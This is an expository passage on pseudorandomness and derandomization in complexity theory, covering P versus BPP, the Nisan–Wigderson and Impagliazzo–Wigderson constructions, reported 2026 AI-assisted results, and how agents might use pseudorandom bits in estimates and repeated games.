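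Complexity theorists use these generators to study whether programs need randomness, by comparing two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and BPP. A problem is in P if a deterministic program solves it in polynomial time. A problem is in BPP if a randomized program runs in polynomial time and answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because repeated runs can reduce the error. For example, a majority vote over 101 independent runs is wrong with probability at most about 0.0003. Every problem in P is also in BPP, since a randomized program can ignore its random bits. It is not known whether BPP contains any other problems.

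The question matters because many theorists identify P with the problems that computers can feasibly solve. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) defend this identification in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*. They recount that Alan Cobham, who helped introduce P in 1965, suggested that testing whether a number is prime might be infeasible. Randomized programs could test this quickly from the 1970s, and a deterministic polynomial-time method followed in 2002.

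Identity testing is the problem of determining whether an expression such as (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² equals zero for all values of its variables. Multiplying out a long expression can produce exponentially many terms, so a randomized program instead substitutes random numbers and checks whether the result is zero. If the expression has degree d and isn't always zero, and each variable takes one of N values at random, the result is zero with probability at most d/N. For degree 100 and values from 1 to 10,000, that is at most 1%. Lance Fortnow mentions this test in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time program that works for every expression.

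### Random enough for a given test

A generator with a 25-bit seed has at most 2²⁵ outputs. If each output is 125 bits long, a test that accepts exactly these outputs will always accept the generator's string, but it will accept 125 coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Every generator whose output is longer than its seed fails a test of this kind, so the definition of pseudorandomness has to limit which tests a generator must pass.

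The usual tests are Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that read a fixed number of bits and return 0 or 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Following the definition in Oliveira (2022), in *Lecture 11 Hardness vs Randomness*, a generator G is pseudorandom against circuits of size s, up to error ε, if every circuit C with at most s gates satisfies

|Pr[C(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[C(coins) = 1]| < ε.

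Theorists say the generator fools these circuits. The logical inductor's definition of pseudorandomness was also relative to a limited reasoner, but it used selection rules and market prices instead of circuits.

Circuits are the right tests because a randomized program with a fixed input is itself a test of its coins, which it reads before outputting yes or no. That input may happen to contain useful information about the generator, but a circuit can have any input built in. A generator that fools every circuit of the right size therefore works for every input.

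Leonard Adleman proved that circuits never need coin tosses, and *Weak derandomization of weak algorithms* (Shaltiel, 2010) explains the theorem. Repeating a randomized program and taking the majority vote can bring its chance of error on any input of length n below 2⁻²ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so a random string of coin tosses gives, on average, fewer than 2⁻ⁿ wrong answers across them. Some string must therefore give no wrong answers, and the circuit for inputs of length n can have that string built in. The proof doesn't provide a quick way to find the string, and a program for P would have to find it.

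### Unpredictable bits

A generator fails some test for randomness if one of its bits can be predicted from the earlier ones. For example, a generator that repeats its 25-bit seed five times produces a string whose 26th bit always equals its first. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator's output passes every test by a small circuit if and only if no small circuit can predict any bit from the bits before it noticeably better than chance.

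Suppose a circuit predicts bit i of a generator's output from the earlier bits with probability 1/2 + δ. A test can run this predictor and accept if the prediction matches bit i. It accepts fair coin tosses with probability exactly 1/2 and the generator's output with probability 1/2 + δ, so it distinguishes the two.

For the other direction, suppose a test accepts the generator's m-bit output with probability at least ε higher than it accepts m coin tosses. (If the difference goes the other way, we reverse the test's answers.) We replace the coin tosses with the generator's bits one at a time, from left to right. For m = 3, this gives four kinds of string, ccc, gcc, ggc and ggg, where c is a coin toss and g is a bit from the generator. The probability of acceptance rises by at least ε over the m replacements, so at least one replacement, say of bit i, raises it by at least ε/m.

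To use this, a predictor for bit i takes the first i − 1 bits of the generator's output, guesses bit i with a coin toss, fills in the rest with coin tosses and runs the test. If the test accepts, the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it switches to the opposite bit.

Suppose the test accepts ggc with probability 0.50 and ggg with probability 0.56. When the predictor guesses the third bit correctly, the string is ggg, so the test accepts with probability 0.56. The guess is correct half the time and the overall rate is 0.50, so the test must accept a wrong guess with probability 0.44. The predictor is right if it guessed correctly and the test accepted, or guessed wrongly and the test rejected. The probability of this is

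1/2 × 0.56 + 1/2 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.56.

In general, the predictor's success rate is 1/2 plus the rise in acceptance at bit i, so at least 1/2 + ε/m. We can replace its coin flips with fixed values, since some fixed values do at least as well as the average, by the argument that opened the section on when a coin helps. With those values built in, the predictor is a circuit hardly bigger than the test.

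The factor 1/m makes the requirement on the generator strict. A generator with a million output bits fools the tests up to an error of 0.1 if no circuit of about the tests' size predicts any bit with probability above 0.5000001. If small circuits can't predict any bit from the earlier ones, they also can't predict any bit from the later ones, because reversing the generator's output doesn't change whether it passes every small test.

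### The Nisan–Wigderson generator

Let f be a function that takes k bits and returns one, and suppose small circuits can't guess its value much better than chance. *Hardness vs. Randomness* (De Boer, 2024) calls such functions highly unpredictable. If the seed z is a string of k random bits, then z followed by f(z) is a string of k + 1 bits that no small circuit can distinguish from random bits. This adds only one bit. Applying f to separate k-bit blocks of a longer seed adds one bit per block, which is still a small gain.

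In 1994 Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson published a generator that gets many more bits by letting the blocks overlap. It applies f to the seed bits in each of many subsets of positions and outputs one bit per subset. Any two subsets share only a few positions, so small circuits can detect almost no relation between the output bits.

Polynomials provide suitable subsets. Suppose a 25-bit seed fills a grid with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 2. Each polynomial p(x) = a + bx + cx² gives the subset that contains the position in row p(x) of each column x.

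| Polynomial | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | row 0 | row 1 | row 2 | row 3 | row 4 |
| x² | row 0 | row 1 | row 4 | row 4 | row 1 |
| x² + 1 | row 1 | row 2 | row 0 | row 0 | row 2 |

There are five choices for each of a, b and c, so there are 125 polynomials and 125 subsets of five positions. The subsets for x and x² share the positions in columns 0 and 1. No two subsets share more than two positions, because two polynomials agree exactly where their difference is zero, and a nonzero polynomial of degree below 3 has at most two zeros, even modulo 5. The whole generator is a few lines long:

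```
generate(seed):
    for each a, b, c from 0 to 4:
        for x from 0 to 4:
            z[x] = seed[x][(a + b*x + c*x*x) mod 5]
        output f(z)
```

It stretches 25 bits to 125.

#### From a successful test to a circuit for f

Suppose a circuit can tell the 125 bits from coin tosses with advantage ε. By Yao's argument, a circuit of about the same size predicts some bit i from the earlier ones with probability at least 1/2 + ε/125. Bit i is f(z), where z consists of the five seed bits in subset i.

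If we fix the other 20 seed bits at the values for which the predictor does best, it still succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + ε/125 over the random choice of z. Each earlier output bit depends on five seed bits, at most two of which belong to z. The rest are fixed, so each earlier bit is a function of at most two bits of z, and a circuit can compute it with at most four gates.

We can therefore build a circuit for f. It receives z, computes the earlier output bits with at most 124 × 4 = 496 gates, passes them to the predictor and returns the prediction. It is correct on at least a fraction 1/2 + ε/125 of all inputs. If no circuit of that size can compute f this accurately, the successful test can't exist.

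The overlaps must be small. If two subsets shared all five positions, computing the earlier bit would mean computing f itself, and the circuit would have no advantage. If they share only *a* positions, a table with 2ᵃ entries is enough to compute the earlier bit.

The example shows the layout, but its output isn't really pseudorandom, because a small circuit can store all 32 values of a five-bit function. With arithmetic modulo 101, the same construction uses a function f of 101 bits and turns a seed of 10,201 bits into an output of 1,030,301 bits. Any two subsets still share at most two positions. If a test distinguished this output from random bits with an advantage of 0.1, it could be converted into a circuit that guesses f with an advantage of about one in ten million, using about 4 million more gates than the test. Counting all possible circuits shows that for most functions of 101 bits,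 no circuit with fewer than 100 trillion gates can guess that well.

Most functions are no use to a generator, though, because the generator has to compute f, and a typical function of 101 bits has no description much shorter than its table of 2¹⁰¹ values. The difficulty is finding a function that is hard for circuits but has a short program. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

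Some generators provably fool weaker tests, without any unproved assumption. Constant-depth circuits, in which every signal passes through a fixed number of layers of gates, must be enormous to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Shaltiel describes generators that use this hardness to fool constant-depth circuits.

A stronger test easily breaks the same generator. Let f be parity in the 25-bit example. The five constant polynomials pick out the rows of the grid, so together they cover every position once, as do the polynomials x, x + 1, x + 2, x + 3 and x + 4. The five output bits from each group therefore have the same parity as the whole seed, so the number of ones among all ten bits is always even. With ten coin tosses, the number of heads would be even only half the time. In larger versions, this test computes the parity of many bits, which constant-depth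 circuits of moderate size can't do.

### The Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem

The construction needs a function that small circuits can barely predict better than chance. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that it can start from a function that small circuits merely fail to compute correctly on every input. Their theorem, as stated in *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma* (Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2000), is that P = BPP if some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time 2^O(n) and has circuit complexity 2^Ω(n) for all but finitely many n.

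E is the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n), where n is the input length. The assumption is that for at least one problem in E, using a separate circuit for each input length doesn't save much work. Specifically, there is a positive constant b such that, for every large enough n, any circuit that solves the problem on all inputs of length n has at least 2^(bn) gates.

A circuit might fail to solve such a problem because of a single input, but a generator needs a function that circuits get wrong on nearly half of all inputs. The proof constructs such a function in three steps. The first extends the original function to a polynomial over a finite field, using a method from *BPP has subexponential time simulations unless EXPTIME has publishable proofs* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues). A polynomial's values at a few points determine its value elsewhere, so a circuit that is right on almost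 all inputs could be corrected to be right on all of them. Every small circuit must therefore be wrong on a noticeable share of inputs. The second step raises that share to a constant fraction, and the third raises it to almost half.

The last step uses another result of Yao's, the XOR lemma, which concerns the parity of f's values on several independent inputs. Suppose circuits get f right on at most 90% of inputs. If their errors were independent, a circuit that guessed k values would get their parity right with probability

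1/2 + 1/2 × 0.8ᵏ,

which is about 0.554 for k = 10 and 0.500007 for k = 50. The lemma shows that small circuits can't do much better than this by any other method.

But k independent inputs of n bits take up kn bits. If k is as large as n, the new function has inputs of length N = n², so its hardness of 2^(bn) is only 2^(b√N), which is no longer exponential in the input length. In *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits*, Impagliazzo and Wigderson solved this by generating the n inputs from a seed whose length is only proportional to n. The inputs are no longer fully independent, but they proved that the parity is still almost unpredictable. Sudan and colleagues later found a proof that avoids the lemma. They treat the table of f's values as a message and encode it with an error-correcting code. A circuit that guesses the encoded function slightly better than chance is then in effect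 a badly damaged copy of the encoded message, from which a decoder can recover f.

According to the theorem, as Clementi, Rolim and Trevisan put it in *Recent Advances Towards Proving P = BPP*, either P = BPP or circuits of size 2^o(n) can solve every problem in E. The second possibility would mean that circuits could greatly speed up every exponential-time calculation, even unrelated ones. Most complexity theorists find this much harder to believe, so they expect that P = BPP.

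### Running every seed

A generator still needs a random seed, but if the seed is short enough, a program can try every possible seed instead of choosing one at random.

A randomized program that tosses m coins can be made deterministic with a generator that fools it up to an error of 0.1. The deterministic version runs the program once for each seed, using the generator's output in place of the coins, and returns the more common answer. If the right answer is yes, the program outputs yes with probability at least 2/3 when it uses coins, so it outputs yes for more than 56% of the seeds. If the right answer is no, it outputs yes for fewer than 44%. The majority answer is therefore right on every input.

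The number of runs depends on the length of the seed. If m is 1,000 and the seed has 3 log₂ m bits, or about 30, there are about a billion seeds. Trying them all is slow, but it takes only m³ runs, which is polynomial in m, while trying every sequence of 1,000 coin tosses would take about 10³⁰¹. Under the assumption of the Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem, the seed's length is proportional to log m. The generator runs in time polynomial in m because, although computing f takes time exponential in the length of its input, that input has only about log m bits.

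The polynomial construction needs a seed of k² positions when f takes k bits, so if k is proportional to log m, there are about m^(log m) seeds, which is more than polynomial. A more compact design has a seed length proportional to k and allows two subsets to share a small fixed fraction of their k positions. Random subsets usually overlap this little, and a deterministic program can find suitable ones by choosing them one at a time and checking each candidate against those already chosen. The tables for the earlier bits then grow exponentially in k, but the exponent is small enough that they stay much smaller than any circuit for f.

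Babai and colleagues had already proved a weaker result from a weaker assumption. If polynomial-size circuits cannot solve some problem that is solvable in exponential time, then deterministic programs can simulate BPP in subexponential time for infinitely many input lengths. Subexponential here means less than 2^(n^δ) for every positive δ.

Trying every seed removes the need for randomness in a calculation with one right answer, which is different from making an agent unpredictable. It also works only when running time is the scarce resource. Suppose two people want to check over the phone whether their million-bit files are identical. Any deterministic method that always works has to transmit about a million bits in the worst case. With randomness, one of them can pick a random prime number of moderate size, treat the file as a large number, divide it by the prime, and read out the prime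 and the remainder. This takes a few dozen bits and is very unlikely to miss a difference. Shaltiel cites such exponential gaps in communication as cases where randomness provably helps.

### Does derandomization require hard functions?

The theorem shows that hard functions are sufficient to remove the need for coin flips, and partial converses show that some hardness is also necessary. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson proved in *In search of an easy witness* that derandomizing promise-BPP would imply that NEXP contains a problem that no circuits of polynomial size can solve. Promise-BPP is a broader version of BPP in which the program has to be reliable only on certain inputs. For example, the task may be to decide whether a given circuit accepts at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 of all strings, with any answer allowed if the fraction is in between. NEXP is the class of problems for which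 a program can check a proof of a yes answer in exponential time.

Kabanets and Impagliazzo, in *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests Means Proving Circuit Lower Bounds*, showed that even a fast deterministic program for polynomial identity testing would imply at least one of two lower bounds. Either NEXP contains problems that polynomial-size Boolean circuits cannot solve, or the permanent requires arithmetic circuits of more than polynomial size. Arithmetic circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The permanent is the determinant without the minus signs, so for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad + bc instead of ad − bc.

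These theorems explain why derandomization has been so difficult, because achieving it would also prove a lower bound on circuit size, and such proofs are rare. But the Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem assumes more hardness than derandomization is known to require. The theorem starts from a problem in E that needs circuits of exponential size, while the converse gives only a problem in NEXP that needs circuits of more than polynomial size. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, it is a longstanding open problem whether the stronger assumption is necessary, and recent work suggests that it may not be.

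Derandomization may not need a pseudorandom generator, because a generator does more than the task requires. It produces the same strings for every input, so it has to fool every circuit of a given size. Chen and Tell (2023) survey approaches that use weaker objects. In one of these, the strings that replace the coin flips depend on the input x, and they have to work only for the given program on that x.

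The hard function also changes to one that a deterministic program can compute in polynomial time, but that every randomized program with a smaller time limit fails to compute on all but finitely many inputs. Its output must be many bits long, since a program could guess a single bit. The strings that replace the coins on an input x come from the steps of computing the function on x. If these strings gave the wrong result, a randomized program could use that failure to compute the function quickly on x, which contradicts its hardness there. The construction requires some further conditions on how the function is computed. Its advantage is that it relies on hardness for programs, input by input, rather than for circuits, which can have anything built in.

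Chen and colleagues note that researchers have recently found several conditions equivalent to derandomizing promise-BPP. Trying every seed can make a fast program very slow, and Chen and Tell ask whether programs could do without random bits and still run almost as fast.

### Generators that are slower than their tests

Cryptographers need a different kind of generator, because a spy may spend a year analyzing bits that an encryption program produced in a millisecond. A cryptographic generator therefore runs within a fixed polynomial time limit but must fool every polynomial-time test, including tests that run much longer than the generator does.

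A Nisan–Wigderson generator can run longer than the tests it fools. This is acceptable for derandomization because the test is a known program that has a known running time and won't adapt. If the program takes n² steps, the generator can take n¹⁰. But anyone with enough time to run the generator on every seed can break it. With a 30-bit seed, an opponent can produce all of the roughly one billion outputs and check whether a given string is among them.

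A cryptographic seed must be long enough that trying every possible value is infeasible. A 256-bit seed, for example, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. This length also makes cryptographic generators less useful for removing randomness from an algorithm by running it on every seed. If the seed has m^δ bits, that takes 2^(m^δ) runs, which is subexponential but not polynomial.

The two kinds also depend on different assumptions. Cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. If P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check was also quick to solve, there would be no one-way functions and therefore no cryptographic generators.

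Nisan–Wigderson generators would still work even if P = NP. A program could then search in time 2^O(n) for the first table of 2ⁿ values that no small circuit computes, and this table would define the hard function that the Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem requires. So P = NP implies P = BPP.

Clemens Lautemann gave a more direct proof of the same implication, which Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). Suppose a randomized program rarely makes mistakes. If the right answer is yes, almost every string of coin tosses leads to yes, and a few shifted copies of this set cover all possible strings. If the right answer is no, so few strings lead to yes that a few shifted copies can't cover everything. The problem thus becomes a question of the form "are there shifts such that every string is covered?", and if P = NP, a polynomial-time program can answer all such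 questions. A proof that P ≠ BPP would therefore also be a proof that P ≠ NP.

### The position at the end of 2026

In 2026 researchers and AI systems settled several old problems about randomness and hardness, but P versus BPP was not among them.

On October 6, OpenAI published a proof, written by one of its models, that L = RL = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. RL and BPL are its randomized versions, where RL programs may err on only one of the two answers and BPL programs may err on either. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the result as a full derandomization of randomized log space, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) calls L = BPL "one of the great derandomization conjectures short of P=BPP". OpenAI later released a version of the proof in the proof-checking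 language Lean.

The new result on BPL does not help with P versus BPP, because the problems in BPL were already known to be in P. A program with c log₂ n bits of memory has only about nᶜ possible memory states. A deterministic program with more memory can list these states, update the probability of each after every step, and calculate the exact chance that the original program answers yes. The new result achieves the derandomization without the extra memory. A program for a problem in BPP may use polynomially many bits of memory, which can make the list of states exponentially long.

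Another derandomization concerns parallel computing. Bipartite matching is the problem of pairing up two groups of n people so that everyone gets a willing partner. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that five researchers proved in June that this problem is in NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve together in time polynomial in log n. Since the 1980s, a method by Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani had achieved this speed with random bits. It gives every possible couple a random weight, so that one complete pairing probably has a lower total weight than any other, and the processors can then all search for that pairing. The new proof removes the random bits. Deterministic, non-parallel programs could already solve the problem in polynomial time, so this result doesn't bear on P versus BPP either, but it shows that randomness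 can be unnecessary where it long seemed to be needed.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song also published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest networks that connect a given set of points. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that only a randomized algorithm had been that fast before, and that the main ideas for the new one came from an AI model. The October results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) include deterministic factorization of polynomials over prime fields, long a standard example of a task for which the fast methods were randomized. Each of these results removes the need for randomness in one task, while P = BPP would remove it for every yes-or-no problem in BPP.

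#### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This is equivalent to the permanent having no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, this is n² for n = 256, n³ for n = 2²⁷ and n⁴ for n = 2⁶⁴. The exponent keeps growing with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is far below exponential.

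Kabanets and Impagliazzo had used this kind of hardness. They proved that if the permanent needs arithmetic circuits of more than polynomial size, a deterministic program can do identity testing in subexponential time for arithmetic formulas, which are circuits that never reuse an intermediate result. Their method is an algebraic version of the Nisan–Wigderson generator, with the permanent as its hard function. Because VP ≠ VNP has been proved, this result no longer depends on an assumption.

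A fast deterministic identity test was known to imply at least one of two lower bounds. The proof establishes one of them, so finding such a test would no longer require a breakthrough on circuits. Derandomizing promise-BPP would still require such a breakthrough, because it would imply the unproved statement about NEXP.

VP ≠ VNP does not imply that P = BPP. The Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem requires an exponential lower bound for Boolean circuits, which work on bits. Fortnow points out that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean circuits, and that VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply the corresponding Boolean lower bound.

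#### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive constant c. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

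2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The improvement over exponential time grows extremely slowly. Ignoring the constant again, the exponent is n when n is 65,536 and falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶.

*On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds* (2023) assumes that even randomized algorithms need 2^(cn) steps for 3-SAT, and derives from this a derandomization of BPP that works on average and runs in nearly polynomial time. The new algorithm is deterministic, but it also refutes this assumption, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that ignores its coins. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs another proof.

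The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't affect the Impagliazzo–Wigderson assumption, which requires only that some problem in E be exponentially hard for circuits. E contains problems that are probably much harder than 3-SAT, and the algorithm doesn't even extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Still, many researchers had trusted the exponential time hypothesis, so its failure is a reason to be less sure of other hardness assumptions that rest mainly on nobody having found a fast algorithm.

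#### What is still unproved

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved that P = BPP. Aaronson observed in October that the hundreds of results OpenAI had just published included neither P = BPP nor the statement about NEXP, though he had little doubt that OpenAI had tried to prove them.

Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be resolved. After OpenAI proved an unexpected lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A week later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because there are no good approaches to proving that every efficient algorithm fails. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle P versus BPP. It would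 rule out fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP, but the known route to P = BPP needs a problem in E that no circuit of less than exponential size can solve.

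## Can an agent replace its coins with pseudorandom bits?

An agent may toss coins to calculate something, as when it runs its decision routine on a random sample to estimate how often the routine outputs yes. It may also toss them to keep others from predicting it, as in Matching Pennies. Pseudorandom bits can serve both purposes, but under different conditions. In a calculation, the program that reads the bits only has to give about the same result as it would with random ones, and everyone may know the seed. In a game, the opponent must not know the seed or be able to tell the bits from random ones.

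### Estimates that come out the same every time

Suppose an agent's decision routine tosses coins and returns yes with probability 0.7. If the agent estimates this probability by running the routine 660 times with fresh coins, the estimate is typically off by about 2 percentage points, so it might be 0.69 the first time and 0.71 the next. This difference can matter if one part of the agent starts a project only when the estimate is at least 0.7, and another part repeats the calculation to work out whether the project has started. Each estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of 0.7, so the two parts disagree about half the time.

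*Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (2016) describes the same problem for circuits, where random sampling gives different estimates of how often a circuit accepts. Rounding the estimates doesn't solve it. If the agent rounds to the nearest tenth, it will almost always get 0.7 here, but for a routine with a true probability of 0.65, it will get 0.6 sometimes and 0.7 other times.

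If the generator has few seeds, the agent can instead run the routine once for every seed and compute the fraction of runs that return yes. This calculation uses no coins, so every part or copy of the agent that repeats it will get the same answer.

For example, a generator can turn a two-bit seed into three bits by adding a bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens when an agent uses this generator to average two routines.

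| Seed | Output | Routine A: yes unless the first two bits are both 1 | Routine B: yes if the number of ones is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | yes | yes |
| 01 | 011 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 101 | yes | yes |
| 11 | 110 | no | yes |
| Estimate | | 3/4 | 1 |
| True probability | | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The estimate for routine A is exactly right, whereas four runs with real coins would give 3/4 only 42% of the time. The estimate for routine B is badly wrong, and repeating the calculation will never reveal the error. The generator fools any routine that reads only two of the three bits, because every pair of bits takes each of its four values equally often, but routine B reads all three. A reproducible estimate is therefore accurate only if the generator fools the routine that the agent is averaging.

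To cover routines in general, the agent needs a generator that fools every program of a given running time and still has few enough seeds to try. The known constructions depend on the unproved assumption of the Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem. They are also slow, since trying every 30-bit seed takes about a billion runs instead of 660. An agent that has its own source code may not need one generator for all programs. It could instead look for a deterministic method that examines the code, which complexity theorists call white-box derandomization. One such method lists the memory states of a routine that uses very little memory.

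The agent could instead keep its coins and use a pseudodeterministic program, which gives the same estimate in nearly every run. *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* (Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2021) proves that a polynomial-time program of this kind exists for circuits if and only if every problem in promise-BPP has a solution in BPP. Such a solution must give the same answer in most runs even on inputs where the promise problem allows any answer, whereas other randomized programs for the problem may answer yes in one run and no in the next on those inputs.

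Slower pseudodeterministic methods need no unproved assumption. The 2016 paper gives one that runs in time 2^O(n^ε) for any positive ε. It is guaranteed to work only for infinitely many input lengths, and only for most circuits from any source that is quick to sample. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021) proves a version for circuits of any fixed polynomial size. In one case of its proof, randomized programs can quickly solve problems that need only polynomial memory. They can then count exactly how many strings a circuit accepts, and that count is the same in every run.

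### When the agent acts on its estimate

A routine that calculates this estimate for itself never finishes, because each run has to start another run for every seed. The agent can avoid this by giving the routine a forecast q as input and searching for a q that matches the resulting estimate. This search is the fixed-point problem again, and enumerating seeds can make it harder.

The person in the earlier example does a chore with probability 0.9 − 0.6q when the forecast is q, so the consistent forecast is 0.5625. They could do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and doing the chore if it is below 0.9 − 0.6q. But if the number comes from a generator with eight seeds, which give 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and so on up to 15/16, no forecast equals its own estimate. For any forecast below 0.5625, at least five of the eight seeds lead to the chore, so the estimate is at least 0.625. For a forecast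 of 0.5625 or more, at most four do, so the estimate is at most 0.5.

With finitely many seeds, the estimate changes in jumps, so it can jump past the forecast without ever equaling it, as it did under the threshold rule. More seeds make the jumps smaller but may not prevent this. The agent can still use the estimates to find where they cross the forecast, here at 0.5625. Its forecast is then wrong by no more than the generator's error if it acts with real coins, but no forecast is exactly right if it acts by picking one of the eight seeds at random.

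### Computing a strategy without coins

An agent can also use this approach to compute a strategy for a game. An equilibrium may require mixing among many actions, which takes many coin tosses. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that a player with n actions can sample about (log n)/ε² actions from its equilibrium mixture and then choose among them with equal probability. If both players do this, the result is probably close to an equilibrium.

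Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, remove the randomness from the sampling. Independent draws need about log n random bits each, or (log n)²/ε² in total, which gives too many combinations to try in polynomial time. They instead take the samples from a random walk on an expander, a network with few links per point in which walks spread out quickly. Each step uses a fixed number of random bits, yet the points along the walk represent the mixture about as well as independent draws. For any fixed ε, the number of possible walks is polynomial in the size of the game, so a deterministic program can try them all and keep one that works.

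This method requires no unproved assumption, but the player must already have an equilibrium. Finding one is easy in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but may be hard in other games.

### Who can predict pseudorandom play?

An observer who knows the agent's code and seed can work out every move. An observer who knows only the code can try every seed if the agent uses a derandomization generator, such as Nisan and Wigderson's, but a cryptographic generator has far too many seeds for that.

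| Observer | Derandomization generator | Cryptographic generator |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the seed and can run the generator | predicts every move | predicts every move |
| Lacks the seed and has less time than the generator allows for | does barely better than chance | does barely better than chance |
| Lacks the seed but can run the derandomization generator on every seed | soon predicts the moves | does barely better than chance |
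| Lacks the seed but has unlimited time | soon predicts the moves | soon predicts the moves |

The observer may be the agent's own self-model. If the self-model can read the seed, pseudorandom bits don't make the agent unpredictable to itself.

If the self-model can't read the seed, whether it can predict the agent's moves depends on the generator. Suppose the agent uses a derandomization generator with a 30-bit seed and has time to run it on all of its roughly one billion seeds. It can compare the outputs with its own past moves. If the outputs of different seeds agree no more often than coin tosses do, each move rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 40 moves, the chance that any wrong seed remains is only about one in a thousand. The generator can therefore hide the agent's next move from an opponent with little time but not from the agent itself.

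If an agent takes its bits from a cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed, a self-model that has the agent's code and all its past moves, but not the seed, can in practice do no better than forecast 1/2 each time. Garrabrant's agents, by contrast, had all the relevant facts and lacked only the time to finish a calculation.

### Playing with too few coins

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) ask how many real coin tosses a player needs. In their game, the winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. The only equilibrium over n rounds is for both players to toss a fair coin every time, which takes n tosses each. They prove that if a player has only (1 − γ)n random bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ points per round on average. Such an opponent can therefore win at least 40 points on average over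 100 rounds against a player with 60 random bits.

If the player tosses a coin for 60 rounds and then follows a fixed pattern, the opponent breaks even at first and wins the last 40 rounds. Spreading the 60 bits over the whole game doesn't help. The opponent knows the player's program, so it can list all 2⁶⁰ possible results of the coin tosses and the moves each would produce. After every round it crosses out the results that don't fit the player's move, then bets on the next move that most of the remaining results would produce.

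Suppose a share p of the remaining results lead to the more common move. The opponent's average winnings in that round are 2p − 1 points, and on average it learns

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the coin tosses. If p is 1/2, it wins nothing on average but learns a full bit. If p is 3/4, it wins 0.5 points and learns 0.81 bits. If p is 1, it wins a point and learns nothing. The points and bits always add up to at least 1, so they add up to at least 100 over the game. There are only 60 bits to learn, so at least 40 of the 100 must be points.

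No exact equilibrium exists if either player is even one toss short. If both players have the same number of coins, an equilibrium in which neither can gain more than γ per round exists exactly when they have at least (1 − γ)n each. In one such equilibrium, both players toss coins until they run out, and then one always plays heads while the other alternates between heads and tails.

An endless game needs only finitely many tosses if later rounds count for less. Suppose each round is worth 1% less than the one before, so that all the rounds together are worth 100 points. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, 917 tosses per player are enough to keep the possible gain from switching strategies below 0.01 points.

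Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the result to biased coins by measuring randomness as entropy, the average number of bits an observer learns from a choice. A player who plays heads with probability 0.9 in every round uses 0.47 bits per round. The theorem guarantees the opponent at least 0.53 points per round, and betting on heads every time earns 0.8.

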